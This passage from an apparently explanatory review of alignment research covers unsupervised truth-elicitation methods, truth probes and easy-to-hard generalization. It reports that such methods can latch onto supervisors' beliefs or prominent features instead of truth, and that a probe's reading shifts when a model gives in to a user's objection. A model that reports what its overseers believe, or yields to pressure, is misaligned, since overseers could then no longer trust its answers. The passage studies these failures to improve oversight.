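The prompts for the political statements and online comments clearly specified which feature to judge, but most methods still picked up the other one. The researchers conclude that these methods pick up whatever is most prominent to the model.

Real data may also be lopsided, and removing the distraction doesn't fix that. The team tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUC of 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect the probe trained on number comparisons, because it never saw these examples. That probe reached an AUC of 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

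Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method should be much less confident about the politics, but the methods tested were about as confident on both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' summary, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Its labels were coherent even though the political questions had no right answer.

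Combining several probes or adding labels from easy questions sometimes helped with these problems, but neither did so reliably. The study didn't test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, and either might do better. Also, nobody would notice a failure on a task without known answers.

### Could the prominent feature be a supervisor's belief?

The tests with Alice and the professor show that an elicitation method can return somebody's opinion instead of the truth when the prompt states or describes that opinion. A grader's misconception about the seasons appears in no prompt, so a method would pick it up only if the model prominently represented what its graders, or people in general, believe. Neither experiment tests this. Researchers could do so by training a student on labels from people with a known misconception, leaving their opinions out of the prompts, and checking whether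 CCS or ICM returns the truth or the misconception.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that simple truth probes transfer well between tasks in capable models, but cautions that they probably detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. The two agree on most questions but differ on common misconceptions, which are the errors supervisors are most likely to share.

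*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is more encouraging. It examined false statements that people in a past era believed. The direction in the model's activations that separated these from other false statements was almost perpendicular to the direction for truth. A model can therefore represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". But the researchers already knew which old beliefs were false, and the text that models learn from reflects the same knowledge. A misconception that nearly everyone holds today would be harder to separate from the truth.

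A probe's reading can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answer, then tracked the unchanged probe's output after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. If a model gives in to an objection, the probe's reading may simply change with the answer.

### Learning from easy questions

Training on easy questions avoids most mistaken labels and gives the student examples of the kind of answer the developer wants, which unsupervised methods lack. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They used seven measures of difficulty, six based on human standards such as school grade. They add that easy data can be the better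 choice even for developers who care only about hard questions, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

The training method also affects how well models generalize from easier tasks to harder ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models were trained only on the simpler versions of a set of tasks. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved their results on the harder versions, and reinforcement learning helped most. Transferring a procedure to a different representation was much more difficult.

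Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found clearer limits. They estimated how hard each question was for language models, using the results of thousands of models on six datasets. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>).

They sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested each model on the other groups. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and models sometimes did worse than before training.

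These results may not conflict with the earlier ones. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty are usually poor predictors of what is hard for models. Many questions that are easy for people are therefore hard for models, so a student trained on them practices on a wide range of difficulty. That may be one reason easy data worked so well for Hase and colleagues. This is good news for developers, who have to choose questions by what people can answer. But the experiments cover questions whose answers people already know, and the gap between those and superhuman tasks could be much larger than the gap between the easy and hard questions tested.

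As the ELK argument showed, even perfect labels on easy questions don't show whether a student has learned to report the truth or to predict its supervisor. Someone also has to judge which questions are easy. People tend to find a question easy when they feel sure of the answer, so the grader would probably include the cause of the seasons.
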